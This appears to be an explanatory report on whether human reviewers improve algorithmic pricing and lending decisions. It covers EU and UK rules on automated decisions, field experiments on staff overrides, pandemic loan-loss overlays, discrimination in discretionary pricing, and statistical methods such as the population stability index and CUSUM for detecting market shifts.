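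In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a loan applicant a poor score and argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It was concerned that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the lender would not be able to. A bank employee's signature is therefore not enough to take the bureau's score outside Article 22, though courts still have to decide how much reliance is "strong".

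Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided customers can contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

The rate at which reviewers disagree with a model doesn't show whether their overrides improve its decisions. A firm might still use that rate to prove that its reviewers are involved, and Green notes that regulators have treated very frequent agreement as a warning sign. Suppose a lender's model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 decisions, so that both agree with the model 95 per cent of the time. If the first reviewer is perfect, all 50 mistakes are corrected. If the second chooses at random,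 two or three mistakes are corrected and 47 or 48 good decisions are spoiled.

The EU's AI Act goes further in describing what reviewers must be able to do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The law also explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Annex III lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk. It does not list house offers, car insurance or home insurance.

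Article 14 does not yet apply to the pricing systems on that list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in use by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders therefore have an incentive to launch early, and may argue with regulators over whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

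The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Firms must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that firms using high-risk systems still face stricter requirements for the competence and training of the people who oversee those systems. Those requirements, too, will apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance pricing from December 2027.

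### Proof first, or less exposure

Green would make an agency prove that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Developers would first test how members of the public use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the staff who will use it in practice. The agency would publish the evidence and could go ahead only after public review and approval. It would also have to keep monitoring the staff, because people's use of an algorithm can change. For example, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

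Public approval has no obvious equivalent at a private firm, but the tests are easy to copy. The invented firm could give its analysts old cases containing 100 known errors. If they caught 80, their true detection rate would probably be between about 71 and 87 per cent. If they caught eight out of ten, it could be anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent, which is too wide a range to rely on.

A firm that cannot show that its reviewers catch faults should assume that nobody will catch the next one. The invented firm's loss of roughly $75 million after a 4 per cent fall in prices covered only the houses it bought over the next 90 days. It would lose about as much again on the 9,000 it already owned. If it can afford to lose only $50 million in total, it should buy about 33 houses a day instead of 100. That would cost it around $470,000 a day in planned margin while the model is sound. Even perfect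 reviewers could prevent only the half of the loss that comes from new purchases, because the firm already owned the other houses when prices fell.

### The defence of oversight

Defenders of human oversight reply that many of the experiments tested badly designed oversight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Where experts did their real tasks and still showed some bias, the evidence of bias was much weaker. Several of the studies that found bias used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. A pricing analyst whose firm will own the house has more reason to check than they did.

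On this view, a firm can give reviewers what the experiments left out, including enough time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A pricing firm should therefore make it as easy to change an offer as to approve it, and allow enough time for either. Green himself cites evidence that people can make better use of an algorithm when they give their own answer first.

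Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they didn't get this feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A house-buying firm can show analysts the sale price of every house they reviewed, including those that owners sold to someone else.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Pricing five houses a week without the model would take each of the invented firm's analysts about 100 minutes. She also recommended simulators, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. But she warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm should tell analysts that it runs tests with planted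 errors, and keep those tests separate from live offers.

None of this helps a reviewer who lacks authority. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, real human control requires that the system respond to people's reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A Zillow analyst who could not change the add-on would not have met the second condition, however well trained.

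Defenders also value oversight for more than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A borrower whose income dropped during an illness can explain that to a loan officer. HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines lending models that pass a case to a person when the prediction is uncertain. The loan officer may approve someone the model would have rejected for lack of data on similar people. But the officer may also reject someone the model would have approved, and if the reason is prejudice, that applicant would have been better off without human review.

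Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. He doubts the improvement will be enough, since training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. He and the defenders of oversight could agree on the tests and still disagree about what a firm may do before the results are in. The defenders would generally let the firm use the model while it improves its oversight, whereas Green's approach would make it wait for the results.

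## Do human changes improve the model's prices?

Some firms have tested what their staff add by comparing results when people could change a model's recommendation with results when they couldn't. None of these firms buys houses. The best evidence comes from car-parts retailers, a fashion chain, a metals supplier and lenders. The studies disagree on whether people help at all.

### Two experiments with car parts

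In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer whose software recommended which car parts to remove from which stores. Merchants, the employees who manage a range of products, could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of stores and let merchants decide in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products, which have long sales histories for software to learn from.

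A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that profitability was 4.92 per cent higher when merchants could adjust the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm than when the algorithm ran alone. The web appendix, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. About two thirds of the gain came from the 10 per cent of products with the highest margins, and nearly all the rest from the next 10 per cent. The adjustments reduced profits on some low-margin products. The merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake.

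Results again differed for new products. Merchants' adjustments cut the average squared forecast error by about 60 per cent on growing products but made almost no difference on established ones. Only 3 per cent of the products were growing.

The two experiments differ in what merchants could change. In the first, they overruled the software's final decision. In the second, they corrected a forecast, and the algorithm still worked out how much stock each store should hold. The first experiment also covered only products that the software had recommended removing, so every override kept a product on the shelf. Either difference could explain the results. If the explanation is what merchants could change, a house-buying firm should let analysts correct the estimated value of a house and leave the software to turn that value into an offer.

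Kesavan and colleagues also worked out how good an adjustment has to be. Write ε for the model's error and η for the change a person makes. If neither is biased, the variance of the adjusted estimate's error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds its own variance, var(η), so it has to offset enough of the model's error to make up for that. The adjusted estimate is more accurate only if

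cov(ε, η) < –½ var(η)

Suppose the invented firm's model has an error of 5 per cent and its analysts' changes have a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The changes reduce the error only if their correlation with the model's errors is below –0.3. If the correlation is –0.5, the error falls to 4.4 per cent. If it is –0.2, the error rises to 5.3 per cent, even though the changes usually go in the right direction.

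In the second case, the analysts know something useful but change the prices too much. If the firm applied only a third of each change, the error would fall to 4.9 per cent. The merchants at the spare-parts chain hardly needed this correction, since the best policy there would have been to apply about 87 per cent of each adjustment, according to the figures in the appendix.

The same study found that a more accurate forecast does not always earn more money, so a firm has to measure how overrides affect both profit and accuracy.

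### How good the model already is

Staff can look skilled because the model is poor. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin examined 2.1 million loans that an American car lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender quoted the car dealer an interest rate, and the dealer negotiated the final rate with the customer, within limits. Dealers changed the rate on about 60 per cent of the loans that the manufacturer was not subsidising.

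The researchers estimated how likely each customer was to accept a loan at different rates, then simulated the lender's profits under other pricing policies. The dealers' changes raised profits by about 11 per cent compared with the lender's own price list. If the lender had set the most profitable rates centrally, using data from all its dealers, its profits would have been about 20 per cent higher still. Letting dealers negotiate on top of those rates would have added only 0.64 per cent.

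So the same dealers were worth 11 per cent to a lender with a weak price list and almost nothing to a lender with a good one. The exact figures depend on the model of customer behaviour, and Phillips and colleagues had no data on competing lenders or on the cost of employing salespeople. The lender may also have set its list knowing that dealers would change it, which would make the dealers look more useful than they were.

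The dealers were better placed to judge what interest rate a customer would accept than whether the customer would repay the loan. On average, they raised rates for the safest borrowers by 14 per cent of the quoted rate and cut them for the riskiest by 6 per cent. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers gave little weight to the risk of default because they didn't bear it directly.

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, developed software that recommended price cuts during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then introduced it more widely but let managers overrule it, and they were reluctant to use it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed its recommendations 61 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and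 46 per cent in franchise countries.

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended keeping. Before the software arrived, they had cut prices whenever stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, and they seem to have carried on doing so. In countries with Zara's own shops, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week that stock was expected to last. Their pay depended on revenue, so the incentive scheme doesn't explain the behaviour. Unsold clothes are easier to notice than lost revenue, much as Zillow's managers could see the number of houses bought long before the profit.

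Zara tried to change this by redesigning the screen. In 2011 the screen began showing managers the revenue measure the software was maximising, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 Zara added the figure from the same week a year earlier. The rate at which franchise managers followed recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers in the other countries. It rose most among those who had followed the software least, and fell slightly among those who had followed it most.

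Between 2010 and 2013, revenue improved as managers followed the software's prices more often, but Zara made the changes everywhere at once, so the improvement may have had other causes. The study also did not compare each overridden price with what the software's price would have earned, so it provides weaker evidence on how much overrides cost than on why managers make them.

Laboratory research also suggests that staff add less when the model is better than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 370 results from 106 experiments (figures from MIT Sloan) that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though it tended to do well on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. This is a demanding test, because a combination can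 beat unaided staff and still do worse than the model. But it is the relevant test for a firm that already has an accurate model and is deciding whether to let staff change prices.

### Which cases to leave to people

A firm could limit overrides to the cases where staff do better than the model. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested this idea at an American metals supplier whose salespeople set a price for each order. They modeled each salesperson from that person's past prices. Each model applied the salesperson's usual reasoning consistently, but had no information that the salesperson lacked.

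For eight working days, the company showed salespeople the price from a model of their own pricing on a random selection of more than 2,000 quotes. They could accept it, move towards it or ignore it. Profit on those quotes was 11 per cent higher than on the others, or about $11 more on each item requested. This supports the argument that inconsistent pricing lowers profit, since the model only added consistency to the salespeople's own pricing.

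Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated letting the models set every price, and found that profits would have been 4.9 per cent higher than with the salespeople's own prices. The gain would have been 7.8 per cent under a system that sent the more complex orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing, to the salespeople and the rest to the model. These simulated figures are not directly comparable with the 11 per cent from the experiment, in which salespeople always made the final decision.

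In a randomised experiment in car lending, however, an algorithm handled complex loans better than people did. *Rise of the Machines* reports that loans approved by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit than loans approved by people, and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people's results got worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

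The difference may come from what the staff knew and what they were rewarded for. A metals salesperson can learn on the phone that a customer needs the order by Friday. The car lender's underwriters did worst, relative to the algorithm, near approval thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Staff with useful information can contribute more in complicated cases, but those with sales targets can also more easily justify the answer they want.

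Evidence from business lending fits this explanation. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company whose clients are suppliers that let business customers pay later. The company's model recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider and invited them to adjust the limit using their own expertise and private information. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18 per cent more than the others did, and the credit quality of their portfolios improved more.

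In that draft, all of the improvement in credit quality came from customers with little public information, namely private firms without a social media account. For other customers, the suppliers' judgement did not measurably improve on the model's results. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but also gained more future orders. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), likewise finds stronger effects for customers without social media accounts and in competitive markets.

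The experiment lasted only a few months, and suppliers in both groups could depart from the model. It also concerned the amount of credit rather than its price, since this kind of lending usually carries no interest. Costello sits on the credit-scoring company's advisory board.

More recent research on a small-business lender in eastern China reaches a similar conclusion. The lender relied on human judgement alone until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then on loan officers advised by AI, according to the research presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on soft information (facts hard to record as data) and less when the officers' interests conflicted with the lender's.

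*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, comes closest to addressing a changing market. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but made them worse when they were under pressure from colleagues or had the wrong incentives. A shift in the housing market would limit the relevant past data and raise uncertainty, and at a firm chasing growth it might well also create that pressure and those incentives.

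### Loan-loss overlays in the pandemic

Those studies mostly tested changes to individual decisions in ordinary conditions, while COVID-19 tested overlays during a severe shift. Banks set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, known as loan-loss provisions, and many use models to predict those losses from figures such as unemployment. Lenders use the same kind of prediction when they set interest rates, although the provisions themselves are not prices.

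In April 2020 unemployment in the United States reached nearly 15 per cent. In earlier recessions, rising unemployment had led to many defaults, and the models had learned that pattern. This time governments sent households money and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, so people who lost their jobs defaulted less often. The link between unemployment and losses changed within weeks, an example of concept drift.

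In March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules used in most large economies outside the United States, said that lenders would need to consider overlays if their models could not reflect the effects of the pandemic and of government support.

Bank managers later used overlays in both directions. Some lowered the models' predictions to allow for government support. When economies recovered and the models began to predict very low losses, many managers added money back. They argued that the support had only delayed defaults and that borrowers would fall behind once it ended.

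Most of the losses banks had feared did not occur. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Quarterly Banking Profile* shows that American banks set aside about $132 billion from profits for expected loan losses in 2020. In 2021 the figure was about minus $31 billion, because banks released money they no longer thought they needed. In the third quarter of that year they wrote off loans at an annual rate of 0.19 per cent, the lowest on record at the time.

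This shows that provisions in 2020 were too high, but not whether overlays made them more or less accurate, because the totals combine the models' output with the managers' changes. Managers who allowed for government support seem to have moved their estimates in the right direction. Those who set money aside for delayed defaults were too cautious, at least through 2021. Both groups recognised that the models had stopped working, but they had no comparable episode to help them judge how large the correction should be.

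A bank that sets aside too much money can release it a year later, but a lender or house buyer that makes an equally cautious change to its prices loses customers at once, and tends to lose the best ones first. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence for responding to a shift with a large, cautious overlay on prices.

Supervisors have since pressed banks to make their overlays more specific. In a 2024 review, *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks*, the European Central Bank criticised "umbrella" overlays, which add one lump sum for general uncertainty, and preferred overlays tied to particular risks and groups of borrowers. Specific overlays are also easier to check, because nobody can tell afterwards which prediction behind a lump sum was wrong. If managers add 2 per cent to expected losses on restaurant loans because support is ending, the bank can later see how many restaurants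 defaulted.

### How a firm can test its own staff

Since results vary so much between firms, a firm needs evidence about its own analysts. For every offer, it should record the model's original price, any overlay, the analyst's estimate, the final price and the reason for the change. If the system saves only the final price, nobody can work out later what price the model would have set. The firm should also record who made the change, because the effects of one good analyst and one bad one can average to zero.

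It then has to compare results fairly, which is harder than it sounds. Firms learn most about the offers that customers accept, and those are a misleading sample. Suppose an analyst at the invented firm picks 100 offers at random and cuts each by $10,000, and that the share of owners who accept falls from 10 to 3 per cent:

| | Accepted | Profit per house bought | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
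| Model's price | 10 | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| Price cut by $10,000 | 3 | $17,000 | $51,000 |

This analyst looks very good if the firm counts only the houses it bought, but the cuts contained no information and cost the firm $19,000. By the same measure, an analyst who raised offers could look worse than they deserve. Zillow made a related mistake when it tested its own offers, because it looked only at owners who had turned them down.

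A house buyer can correct much of this by tracking what houses sell for after their owners reject its offers. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it normally rejects and accept some losses.

The most reliable test is an experiment in which the firm lets analysts change a randomly chosen half of its offers, then compares total profit per offer between the two halves, counting every refused offer as zero. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the commercial effect of managers' overrides at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms set most prices.

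Such experiments need many cases because results vary widely from offer to offer. The invented firm earns an average of $700 per offer, with a standard deviation of about $6,400 if its estimates have an error of 5 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement of $350 per offer, it would need about 5,200 offers in each group. Analysts who review 100 offers a day would take more than ten weeks to finish their group, and the firm would then have to wait for the houses to resell. Starting such a test only after the market had turned would therefore be risky.

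A statistical test from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, needs no change to the way a firm sets prices. It asks whether an expert uses information that the model's features leave out. If a is the analyst's estimate and the analyst knows nothing beyond the features x, then

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

so that once we know the features, the analyst's estimate tells us nothing more about the sale price.

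To run the test, the firm looks through its records for pairs of houses with almost identical features. For example, the model might value two houses on the same street at $382,000 each. The analyst estimates $370,000 for one and $390,000 for the other, and they sell for $365,000 and $395,000. The analyst is wrong by $5,000 on each house. If we swap the two estimates, each is wrong by $25,000, so the analyst apparently saw something that distinguished the houses.

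The result for one pair could be luck, so the firm uses many pairs. For each pair, it tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the estimates, then it adds up the errors across all the pairs. It repeats this, say, 999 times. If the analyst has no extra information, the real estimates should do no better than a typical swapped set. If only nine of the 999 swapped sets do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1 per cent, which is strong evidence that the analyst has extra information.

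Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They found that the doctors used information that a standard risk score left out.

An analyst who passes the test can have real information about each house and still be less accurate than the model overall, as in the example where changes had a correlation of –0.2 with the model's errors, so a pass alone does not justify letting the analyst override freely. The sensible response to a pass is to find out what the analyst is seeing, then either add it to the model or give the analyst's estimate some weight. A failure is also inconclusive, because a firm with few matching pairs might miss real expertise.

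The test is also limited because it measures knowledge of particular houses, whereas managers need knowledge of the market to set an overlay. If an analyst realised that the whole market had fallen by 4 per cent and lowered both estimates in every pair, swapping them would make almost no difference, so the test would not detect what the analyst knew.

Managers' knowledge of the market is much harder to test. A 4 per cent overlay applies one judgement to all 9,000 houses it covers, so the firm learns about only that judgement if it is wrong. It could ask each manager for a written forecast of local prices every month, with a range, and score the forecasts against later sales. After three years it would have 36 forecasts from each manager for each town. Most would come from ordinary months, but a manager who had been consistently overconfident in those months would be a poor choice to set the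 overlay in a crisis.

### Discretion and discrimination

Staff discretion can raise profits by letting staff charge similar customers different prices. In the car-loan study, the gains came from dealers judging how much each customer would pay. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, found that lenders reward dealers for raising the price of a loan, and that many buyers pay less attention to finance charges than to the price of the car. An override that looks skilful because it raised profit may therefore be an extra charge that the customer didn't notice.

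If those customers are more often from one racial group, the result may also be illegal. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department alleged that dealers' mark-ups on loans from Ally, a large car lender, were about 29 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for similar white borrowers. On a $25,000 loan over five years, that is roughly $200. Ally agreed to pay $98 million without admitting wrongdoing. Lenders do not record the race of car buyers, so the agencies estimated it from names and addresses, a method the industry disputed.

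Mortgage lenders also let staff make pricing exceptions, for example to match a competitor's offer. In its *Supervisory Highlights* for summer 2021, the CFPB reported that examiners had found lenders discriminating against Black and female borrowers when granting these exceptions. Some lenders had not kept records that justified the exceptions. A log of overrides would have shown whether the exceptions made money and who received them.

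Removing discretion has side effects. Several banks stopped letting car dealers mark up interest rates and instead paid them a fixed percentage of each loan. *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market*, by Jiang, Wei and colleagues, found that rates at these banks fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. Yet the banks' share of low-score customers fell, and their share of high-score customers grew. Dealers probably sent loans to whichever lender paid them more. If so, low-score customers missed some of the benefit of the lower rates.

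An algorithm can also charge one group more than another. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more for American mortgages than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones.

Human review can sometimes reduce unfairness. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Reviewing a recommendation this way is quite different from negotiating a price with a customer for commission.

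U.S. federal agencies are now much less likely to pursue cases that rest on unequal results alone. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give low priority to disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more without good reason. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the CFPB proposed removing the theory from its lending rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still bans intentional discrimination, and some states have their own laws. Because the Act generally allows five years to sue, a lender may have to explain today's pricing exceptions to a later administration with different priorities.

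## Can a shift be seen before the losses mount?

Staff can correct or stop a failing model only once they know something has changed, and the clearest evidence, the firm's own profits, arrives last. Suppose house prices fall by a little over 6 per cent and the invented firm's model carries on as before. Its estimates are now about $24,500 too high, so the planned margin of $7,000 a house becomes a net loss of $17,500. The firm buys 100 houses a day for 90 days before it resells the first house bought after the fall:

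90 × 100 × $17,500 = $157.5 million

If the generous offers attract 130 owners a day instead of 100, the loss is about $205 million. Stopping after two weeks would limit the loss to between $25 million and $32 million.

The firm doesn't have to wait for those resales. It can watch several things that change sooner, though each leaves something out:

| What the firm watches | Example | Available | What it can miss |
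|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of requests that come from old houses | Same day | Lower prices for familiar houses |
| Model outputs | Average estimate, stated confidence | Same day | Lower prices for familiar houses |
| Customer behaviour | Share of owners who accept | Within days | The reason for the change |
| Early market signals | Price cuts, viewings, agreed sales | Days to weeks | Faults in the firm's own choice of houses |
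| Final outcomes | Resale price after costs | Months | Houses the firm didn't buy |

### Checking the inputs

Lenders rely heavily on input checks because defaults take a long time to appear. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that expects 5 of 100 new customers to default within 12 months. The lender has to wait a year to learn whether the model was right, but it can check at any time whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data.

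The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The firm divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins. It then compares the expected share of cases in each bin, E, which comes from the training data, with the share it now observes, O:

PSI = Σ (O – E) × ln(O / E)

Suppose the invented firm sorts houses into four age groups that each made up 25 per cent of its training data. This month the groups make up 15, 20, 25 and 40 per cent of requests.

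| Age group | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Newer | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Older | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Oldest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.133 |

By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed. The firm's 0.13 is therefore a moderate change. But Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, point out that banks use these thresholds without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

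The index is less reliable when there are few cases. With four bins and no real change, chance produces an average index of about 3/n, where n is the number of new cases. For the invented firm's 1,000 daily offers, that average is 0.003, so an index of 0.13 would be overwhelming evidence that the mix of houses had changed. For the 50 offers in a single town, the average is 0.06, and the index would pass 0.10 by chance about one day in six. Chance can also keep the index below the upper threshold of 0.25 when there is a real shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated shift whose index averaged above 0.25 but fell below it in 27.5 per cent of the samples.

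Replacing the thresholds with a test of statistical significance creates the opposite problem, because in a large sample even a trivial difference is significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for drift was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The Federal Reserve's current guidance refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself, and gives no figures. A sensible way to choose a threshold is to calculate the index for past months in which the model worked well and see how high it went.

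A high index also needs explaining. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, so every applicant looks riskier although nobody's finances have changed.

Input checks work best when the data themselves are faulty. If a supplier starts sending floor areas in square metres instead of square feet, the example firm can see the change the same day. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) stresses that such a fault needs a different response than concept drift does, because retraining a model on corrupted data makes it worse.

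### Why input checks miss a fall in prices

After a general fall in prices, the model still receives the same kinds of house with the same features, so the index stays near zero. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this limitation on about 590,000 online card transactions, with monitors that used only the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence. Adding noise to three features changed the monitors' readings in all five 30-day test periods. In another test, Solozobov left the features unchanged and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The monitors did not detect this change in any of the five periods.

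That result follows from the design, since monitors that don't use outcome data must give the same readings when only the outcomes change. In real shifts, the features often change too. A rise in mortgage rates, for example, lowers prices and may also change which owners ask for an offer. When Solozobov altered both features and outcomes, the monitors reacted in all five periods, but only to the features. A firm might therefore notice concept drift through changes in the features, but it can't count on doing so.

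*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mental-health classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while the input monitors gave no reliable signal. Because the monitors tested 22 features at each step, they raised occasional alarms, including some before anything had changed.

Watching the model's estimates adds little, because the model calculates them from the same inputs. Averages can also hide changes, since the average estimate may not move if requests shift towards both very cheap and very expensive houses. The model's stated confidence is no better guide, because it can stay high after a shift even when the estimates are wrong. A second model is more useful if it learns from different data. The invented firm could retrain a simple model every week on recent public sales and watch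 whether its estimates drift below the main model's. Solozobov expects comparisons between models to catch some concept drift, but did not test this.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan trained a second model to predict from the inputs where the first would make large errors, then tracked how many such cases arrived. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly but ranked cases by likely error well enough for this purpose. The researchers tested the method on data about house prices, credit, health and bicycle hire, creating shifts by leaving certain kinds of case out of the training data and introducing them afterwards. The method caught 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false.

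The method caught only 48 per cent of harmful shifts when tested on real differences between American states and years, although just 2 per cent of its alarms were false. The average alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began, or less than half a day of offers for the invented firm. The method would be a good way to notice an influx of 1920s bungalows, but it would not reveal that ordinary suburban houses had lost 6 per cent of their value, because the second model also learned from the old prices.

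### Adding up small changes in acceptances

Owners know the local market, so their response to the firm's offers may change before resale results do. The invented firm makes 1,000 offers a day, and owners accept about 100. If each owner decides independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A rise to 130 would be about three standard deviations above the average, which would rarely happen by chance.

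Smaller changes take longer to stand out, and a rule that judges each day separately may never catch them. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t–1) + z_t – k)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds the usual count. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of quiet days can't offset a later rise. The firm raises an alarm when the sum passes a level h.

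At 130 acceptances a day, z is about 3.2, so the sum reaches 2.7 on the first day and 5.3 on the second. With h set at 5, the alarm goes off after two days. By then the firm has bought 260 houses, on which it will lose about $4.6 million.

Choosing h means trading false alarms against delay. These are approximate averages for the invented firm, with k at 0.5:

| Alarm level h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect 105 acceptances | Days to detect 110 | Days to detect 130 |
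|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 340 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 940 | 34 | 10 | 2 |

A high alarm level barely delays the detection of large shifts, but it doubles the wait for small ones. Monitoring each town separately also slows detection. With 50 offers and five acceptances a day, a 30 per cent rise in one town takes about 19 days to trigger an alarm at h = 5. Running a separate sum for each of the 20 towns would also produce a false alarm roughly every seven weeks.

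*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), which credits the method to Page's work in 1954, warns that it makes strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. For a firm that buys houses, the weak point is the assumed usual number of acceptances. If spring normally brings 105 acceptances a day and the firm still expects 100, it will get a false alarm every few weeks. Comparing each week with the same season in earlier years reduces these false alarms.

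The firm should keep a second sum to track falls in acceptances, since owners turn down offers when the model lags a rising market, as Zillow's model apparently did in early 2021. Neither sum will help if owners take as long to notice a price change as the model takes to adjust to it.

### A better product or an overpayment

A rise in acceptances doesn't show that the firm is paying too much. Owners might prefer a new app or a more flexible moving date, or a rival might have left town. Opendoor's chart of acceptances at each spread could not settle this question, because the company measures the spread from its own estimates. The firm needs evidence about prices that doesn't depend on the model:

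| Evidence | If the product has improved | If estimates are too high | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent valuations of accepted houses | Close to the model's estimates | Clearly below them | Days |
| The firm's own listings | Viewings and bids as usual | Fewer bids, more price cuts | Weeks |
| Later sale prices of houses whose owners declined | Same gap from the estimate as before | Lower than before, relative to the estimate | Weeks to months |

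Independent valuations are the quickest way to detect a shift. In about 17 hours, analysts could value 50 houses whose sellers recently accepted offers, without seeing the model's figures. As with the random sample of offers suggested earlier, the average gap between the analysts' values and the model's matters more than the gap on any one house, and an average of 6 per cent would be hard to dismiss. The analysts must use this week's evidence, or they will repeat the model's mistake.

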